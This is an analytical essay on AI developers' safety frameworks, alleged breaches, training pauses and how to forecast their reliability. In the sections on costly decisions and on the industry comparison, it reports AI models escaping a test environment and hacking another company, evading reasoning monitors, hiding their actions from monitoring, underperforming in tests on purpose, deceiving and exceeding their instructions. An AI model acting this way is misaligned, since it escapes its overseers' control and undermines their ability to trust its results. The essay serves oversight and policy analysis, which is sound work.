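All these remedies come after the event. When inspectors find a lapse, a regulator can also write down how serious it seems and how likely it is to lead to harm. People can't be trusted to remember such estimates accurately. In early 1972 Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. They kept the answers and later asked the students to recall them. The students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

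## AI developers' lapses and costly decisions so far

AI developers have a short record, and nobody knows how it will end. Hindsight therefore can't distort it as it distorts the histories of Boeing and BP, but there is also much less evidence. Most of that evidence is accusations that companies broke their own rules, along with a few decisions in which a company gave up time or money for safety.

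### Safety frameworks and the Californian law

A safety framework is an AI developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding to the results. Most frameworks work roughly like this:

1. The company lists the risks it will test for, such as helping people to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.
2. It sets a threshold for each risk.
3. It tests new models to see whether they cross a threshold.
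4. If a model does, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back until it has them.

OpenAI's main safety framework is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's is the Risk Management Framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders they would follow such rules.

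Those promises had no legal force. In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Since January 2026 large developers have had to write, publish and follow a framework. The law also set up a system for reporting critical safety incidents and extended whistleblower protections. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

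SB 53 largely lets companies write their own rules. A company that breaks them is acting much as Facebook did when it broke its promise to the Federal Trade Commission, except that the commission had agreed to the terms of that promise. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks letting companies write the rules may be a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

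### What writers infer from the older disasters

In July 2024, just after Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud, the Center for AI Policy inferred that companies under commercial pressure can't regulate themselves and called for binding commitments with enforcement. It contrasted aviation, which has safety laws, with AI, which then had almost none. But Boeing is an awkward example for this argument, since the 737 MAX went through compulsory certification and the regulator still missed the danger. The case supports independent checking more than legislation as such.

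Barkett and colleagues infer that safety teams, model tests and published policies protect the public less than they seem to, because a company can complete every process and still drift towards disaster. They compare developers that test their own models with the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf. But they admit that researchers' resignations and revised safety policies are consistent both with such drift and with companies learning under difficult conditions.

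Johann Rehberger's essay on normalised deviance bears more on how people use AI than on whether developers keep their promises.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw the most cautious inference, arguing only that outsiders should not rely on AI companies to check themselves, given the mixed record of self-checking in other industries. This would be a good reason for audits even if small lapses did not predict disasters. They want independent auditors to see confidential information and choose their own criteria, which would avoid the main weakness of Facebook's privacy assessments. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

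### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that compares AI companies' actions with their promises. It is a critic, not a regulator, so its readings of the companies' rules are open to dispute. Gallagher describes three of the cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

xAI provides the clearest example. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, the company published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored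 49%, just under the limit.

The case against Google depends on an inference. Its framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong. But a mode that reasons for longer can also score higher without a new model.

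In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI's interpretation is also hard to apply, because the company says it has no robust way to test for that kind of independence.

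The second OpenAI case is easier to check. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Forlini reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that the company has broken SB 53 at least three times this year.

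OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. The missing tiers could therefore be a paperwork lapse, like Boeing's late fuel-tank instructions. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. The missing tiers therefore concern the hazard that caused OpenAI's worst incidents this summer, which makes their absence more worrying than an ordinary late filing.

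### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards. This does not count as a lapse because Anthropic changed a voluntary rule rather than breaching it.

Anthropic's policy change may still be informative under Barkett and colleagues' test, which is whether a company loosens its rules in response to safety findings or to competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cited competition, telling TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the threat of a costly pause had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not believe Anthropic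 had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A looser rule could in principle make a company more honest in its testing, because less would depend on the results.

Gallagher also criticises the separate framework that Anthropic published just before SB 53 took effect. She says it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic could therefore break its stricter policy and still pass an inspection for legal compliance.

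### Decisions that cost something

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The breach caught OpenAI's officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI then made several costly decisions, and Anthropic made a similar one after incidents of its own.

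| Decision | Known cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI postpones an open-weight model (July 2025) | A second delay, of unstated length | No incident reported beforehand |
| OpenAI halts some work on Astra (August 2026) | Release just under four weeks later | After Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved |
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models (summer 2026) | Two weeks | After Hugging Face |
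| OpenAI puts its largest planned training run on hold (summer 2026) | A delay with no stated end | After Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models (summer 2026) | Several weeks | After two incidents |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September 2026) | About a week | After further incidents |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | A release planned for October | Before release, but after the other incidents |

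The first decision concerned an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone would be able to download. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it needed time for more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). A developer can't recall such a model once people have copies, so OpenAI had a strong reason to test it before release.

#### The August pause and the release of Astra

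OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's account of its response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and later restarted them one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff did smaller experiments.

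OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure. The most specific cost it disclosed is for monitoring, which takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. Because this expense is ongoing, it may be better evidence of a change in priorities than a two-week pause. In the same statement, OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had previously missed some training runs in which models could use tools.

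In a separate case, OpenAI determined on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point while it worked out safeguards. OpenAI seems to have at least partly kept this promise, halting some of the work on Astra and allowing the rest only under its strictest security rules.

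OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September. A model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reasons for thinking Astra was ready, including stronger barriers against misuse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But the company found Astra harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. The public evidence doesn't show whether a pause of a few weeks was long enough to fix the main problems or whether OpenAI was in a hurry.

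#### The September pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI paused training again in late September. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments and to fix the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, but it is unclear whether that included the large run on hold since the summer.

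On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed its instructions without checking back. This is the best example so far of a costly decision based on tests of the model itself, since OpenAI gave up a major release only weeks away. But the decision is hard to separate from the incidents of the previous three months, which had given the company good reason to be cautious.

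#### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause only months earlier. In mid-August it had also said that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company can evidently pause without a written promise, but two examples are too few to show whether a promise makes a pause more likely.

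*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, which means that Google, xAI and Meta had announced nothing comparable by early September. A model that Meta was developing had also hacked another organisation's system during a test. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reported that an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly.

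The pauses may have cost the two companies less than they appear to. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan thought they were competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. Most of the decisions followed an incident, when carrying on would have been embarrassing. But Anthropic made one expensive change earlier, in April, when it began moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

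### How far AI resembles the older industries

The fifth premise of the argument from Boeing is that what is true of the older companies is also true of AI developers. Competition, regulation, knowledge of the hazard and the visibility of lapses all affect whether this premise holds.

**Competition** is the closest match. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX because Airbus was offering a better aircraft, and Karnofsky describes a similar pressure on Anthropic. AI developers may face more pressure than Boeing did, because they have several strong rivals and release new models every few months. But more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026,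 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A rule that binds every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, so these requests are consistent with self-interest as well as concern. As far as the public record shows, none of the older companies made a comparable request before its disaster.

**Regulation** of AI is weaker than regulation of aircraft or drugs. Boeing needed FAA approval to sell an aircraft, and Purdue needed FDA approval to sell a drug, but SB 53 requires no approval before a release. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, a quarter of what Boeing paid over its paperwork and fasteners in 2015. Weaker regulation gives AI developers less reason to fear punishment. It also makes their lapses harder to compare, because counting breaches of self-written rules can make a company with strict rules look worse than one with vague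 rules. For example, xAI could not have broken its limit on dishonesty if it had not published one. California announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

The record on **knowledge of the hazard** is mixed. AI developers discuss their risks openly, and after this summer's incidents both OpenAI and Anthropic quickly identified part of the cause, which is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score by means its developers never intended. Anthropic added that Mythos 5 had kept treating the live internet as a simulation despite evidence that it was real. Since two competitors had the same problem, it may be common to the industry, like the defeat devices in American truck engines. If so, an incident of this kind is a warning about the technology but is little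 evidence of which developer is the most dangerous.

AI developers can identify a hazard more easily than they can measure it. BP could have found the corrosion in its Alaskan pipeline with an existing device, but no established instrument can confirm that an AI model is safe. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when testers pushed it to do so. A developer could therefore follow its framework carefully and still miss the danger, much as PG&E's inspection method could not detect the bad weld at San Bruno.

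Some lapses are easier to see in AI than they were at Boeing. The Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers from published documents alone, within days of Astra's release, whereas many of the cases behind Boeing's settlement stayed out of the news until 2017. But outsiders can't easily see how a company trains and tests its models. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which it found in a review that began only after the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems this year and, Reuters reports, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this. Without that kind of access, outsiders would mostly see lapses in documents,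 whereas the more dangerous problems at Boeing and BP were in the engineering.

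## Reading an AI developer's record before the outcome is known

Nobody knows how any AI developer's history will end, but a comparison with Boeing or BP can lead readers to expect a disaster. Readers who know that 346 people died in the 737 MAX crashes can, in hindsight, see Boeing's late fuel-tank paperwork as the first step towards those crashes. When they then read that OpenAI released a model without the risk tiers it had promised, they may see the same first step and expect the same result.

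### How a borrowed ending distorts a forecast

The simplest mistake is to assume that an AI developer's small safety lapses will probably lead to a costly failure because similar lapses did at earlier companies. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of experiments, reports that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. It suggests that they temporarily assume the possibility is true and then check how well the evidence fits.

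In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this on 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season. The fans read about the seven teams in one division, and some then had to imagine that the Montreal Expos had finished first and explain why. Although they knew the victory was imaginary, these fans gave the Expos a 69% chance of winning on average, compared with 46% among fans who had explained nothing. Readers of an article about how an AI developer could become the next Boeing go through much the same exercise.

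Historical comparisons seem to have a weaker effect than this. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments in which people read a "lesson" from the past and then made a forecast about a current event. In one, some participants read that American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others read that the strikes had prevented something worse. The first group expected Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State to be less successful. But an experiment comparing Catalonia with Kosovo found no effect, and the average effect across all four was only 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The average was 0.24 among people who knew less about the current event. Such comparisons may therefore do little to mislead specialists, but most people who read that an AI company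 resembles Boeing are not specialists.

A second mistake is to pick out the lapses that resemble those that came before past accidents. Sandman observes in *Interpreting Near Misses* that experts, officials and journalists look for precursors after every serious accident. Their accounts of Boeing give readers a preselected list of warning signs, which readers can then use to search an AI developer's files. According to Fischhoff and Beyth, such accounts tend to omit facts that do not fit the known outcome, because people forget or reinterpret them.

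Resemblances are also easy to find. Suppose a developer has made 20 commitments and breaches are independent. If the developer is reliable, with a 5% chance of breaching each commitment in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 64%. If it is unreliable, with a 10% chance of each breach, the chance is 88%. A breach somewhere on the list is therefore only 1.4 times as likely at the unreliable developer. This makes it much weaker evidence of unreliability than a breach of one particular commitment chosen in advance, which is twice as likely there.

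People can also leave out cautious decisions. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra has no obvious counterpart in the usual story of the 737 MAX, so someone looking for parallels can easily overlook it. Boeing's decision to halt MAX flights in May 2017 over possible engine defects is also easy to forget because it doesn't fit that story.

### When nothing terrible has happened

Defenders of a developer can make the opposite error by taking the absence of a catastrophe as proof that its lapses were harmless. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports that managers make the same mistake about near misses. A later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and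 take greater risks.

An uneventful record is some evidence of safety, but it deserves less weight in AI than in most industries, for two reasons. First, the product keeps changing. An engineer can learn something about an aircraft's next flight from a thousand safe flights by the same type, but a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating successful releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh evidence of safety for each generation of models.

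The other reason is that harm may go unnoticed. OpenAI's record, for example, looked better than it was until the company reviewed its agents' activity after the Hugging Face breach.

### An invented forecast

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that exceeds its published risk limits until it has better safeguards. Keeping that promise could one day mean giving up a major release. A forecaster starts with a 30% estimate that the developer would break the promise in that situation.

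In a hypothetical group of 100 such developers, 30 are unreliable and would break the promise when keeping it became expensive, while 70 are reliable and would keep it. The forecaster then learns that the developer published a safety report late. If 90% of unreliable developers and 70% of reliable ones do this, 27 unreliable and 49 reliable developers have a late report. The chance that this developer is unreliable is therefore 27 out of 76, or about 36%, which is only slightly higher than the 30% estimate before the late report.

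Now suppose that the developer has instead released a model above one of its own limits when it had little to lose by complying. If 50% of unreliable developers and 10% of reliable ones have done this, that group contains 15 unreliable developers and 7 reliable ones. The estimated chance that this developer is unreliable rises to 15 out of 22, or about 68%.

These percentages depend heavily on rates that nobody has measured. The table changes one assumption at a time for the release above a limit.

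| Assumption | Chance that the developer would break its promise |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 68% |
| 5% of reliable developers have done it | 81% |
| 20% of reliable developers have done it | 52% |
| 30% of reliable developers have done it | 42% |
| Only 30% of unreliable developers have done it | 56% |
| Starting estimate of 10% | 36% |
| Starting estimate of 50% | 83% |

The estimate depends heavily on the rate among reliable developers, which histories of failed companies can't supply. If a forecaster thinks that rate could be from 5% to 20%, the estimate should be a range from 52% to 81%. The starting estimate matters as much. Someone who begins at 10% and learns of the graver lapse ends up at 36%, the same as someone who begins at 30% and learns only of the late report. So two people who agree on how much a lapse should change the estimate can still disagree about the developer.

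The same method shows how much leaving out contrary evidence can distort an estimate. Suppose the developer that exceeded its limit later cancelled a major release because of poor test results, and that 40% of reliable developers would do this but only 10% of unreliable ones. If the two events are otherwise independent, the estimate falls from 68% to about 35%. A critic who mentioned only the exceeded limit would make the risk look almost twice as high, even though the claim was true.

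Even 68% is only the chance of a broken promise. If one broken promise in 50 led to a disaster, the chance of a disaster from a broken promise would be about 1.4%. Someone thinking of how Boeing's case ended can easily skip this last step.

### Records and dated forecasts

The first safeguard is to grade lapses before anyone knows the outcome. The graders should agree on the scale in advance, including how to treat ambiguous rules, since OpenAI and its critics read the same sentence of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework differently. They could also work from descriptions that omit company names. Graders who follow the industry closely would still recognize the companies, but others could judge a late report without knowing which company was late.

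The record should cover every leading developer, including those that nobody has accused of anything, and list each occasion when keeping a commitment required a significant sacrifice and whether the developer kept it. The list would be incomplete, because outsiders usually learn of a pause only if the company announces it, and a developer that quietly abandons a dangerous project may leave no public trace. Companies also have an interest in publicising their caution. Even a partial list, though, would help to estimate the rates in the invented example.

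Forecasters should compare an AI developer's record with the records of a whole class of similar companies. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investment decisions and found that this approach gave better results than using a few familiar analogies. Private-equity investors have many past deals to draw on, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. A forecaster would have to use a broader class, such as all companies that made safety commitments to a regulator in a given year, and accept that those companies only loosely resemble AI developers.

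Forecasts also need dates and numbers so that people can check them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 68% forecast that the developer will break its promise scores 0.10 if it does and 0.46 if it does not. A single result proves little, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Catastrophes are too rare to provide many results, so it makes sense to forecast smaller events too, such as whether a developer will publish its next safety report on time or delay a model that crosses a threshold.

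Estimates of whether a developer will fail are likely to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. They were especially prone to believing false statements, which suggests that asking only whether a developer will fail could produce estimates that are too high. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

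The officials answered a survey quickly, and careful written forecasts may be better. The same article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident.

### Imagining both endings

Explaining a second possible outcome can undo the effect of explaining the first. Some of Hirt and Markman's baseball fans explained an Expos victory and then a St. Louis Cardinals victory. They gave the Expos a 45% chance, almost the same as fans who had explained nothing. They also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who went on to win the division, higher than fans who had explained only an Expos victory did, although nobody had asked them to think about the Phillies. Considering one alternative apparently led them to consider others.

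The alternative had to be believable. Fans who explained a victory by the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, still gave the Expos 64%. A story in which an AI developer never breaks another rule would probably be just as useless. A better story might have the developer publish two more reports late, then give up a profitable release when its own tests go badly.

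The best-known exercise of this kind is the premortem, in which participants imagine only a bad outcome. Before a project starts, team members assume that it has failed, and each writes down the reasons. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers do this before releasing a model.

*The premortem*, by Collins, shows that the evidence for premortems is thin. A 1989 experiment found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened, but the experiment did not measure whether the reasons were any good. Gary Klein, who recommended the method to managers in 2007, described the result as a 30% improvement in identifying reasons correctly. In a more encouraging later study, Gallop and Bischoff had 101 experienced managers and engineers assess a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a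 premortem found more risks that an expert panel rated both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the serious risks that people had missed in the real project.

Other results are mixed. In *Improving Planning*, teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises after a premortem, but in a second experiment, people who did a premortem did not differ significantly in the number of reasons and solutions they produced from those who simply imagined the worst case. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports studies of 2,345 people predicting sports results or pursuing their own goals. Premortems reduced participants' overconfidence but made them more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, and participants did no more to improve their results. An AI developer's staff might similarly use a premortem to dwell on hackers and competitors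 and say little about the developer's own deadlines.

Premortems look more useful for finding hazards than for estimating how likely a disaster is, because assuming a failure and then explaining it makes failure seem more probable. A forecaster who uses one should also explain how success could plausibly happen before estimating the probability of failure.

### Acting before the data arrive

Someone worried about AI could object that this takes too long. Barkett and colleagues point out that the full record of an organisation's drift towards failure exists only after the failure. They add that a large enough AI accident might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn from it. Aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX and study what went wrong. If an AI disaster allowed no second attempt, a forecaster who waited for a reliable likelihood ratio would get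 it too late. With so few developers, the data might never be good enough to produce one.

The objection is right about waiting, but precautions can be justified without claiming that lapses predict failure. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and independent inspections costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. The inspections would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, five times their cost, so they are worth having even if the developer has never filed a late report. If a late report raised the risk by a quarter, the inspections would be worth somewhat more, but the decision would be the same. The case for them is stronger when the harm is irreversible, though such harm is harder to price.

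Brundage and colleagues' case for outside audits of AI companies works this way, as does Barkett and colleagues' proposal that a developer should have to show a model is safe before each wider stage of release, so that critics don't have to prove it dangerous. A regulator can also penalise a missing report simply because the law requires one.

This reasoning does not justify every precaution. A year-long halt to development would cost far more than an inspection, so its supporters would need a better estimate of the danger and of how much the halt would reduce it. Precautions that apply to every developer also do not help a regulator decide which one to examine first. If the regulator has only enough inspectors for one company, it has good reason to start with one whose release exceeded the company's own limit, but only weak reason to start with one that filed a report late.
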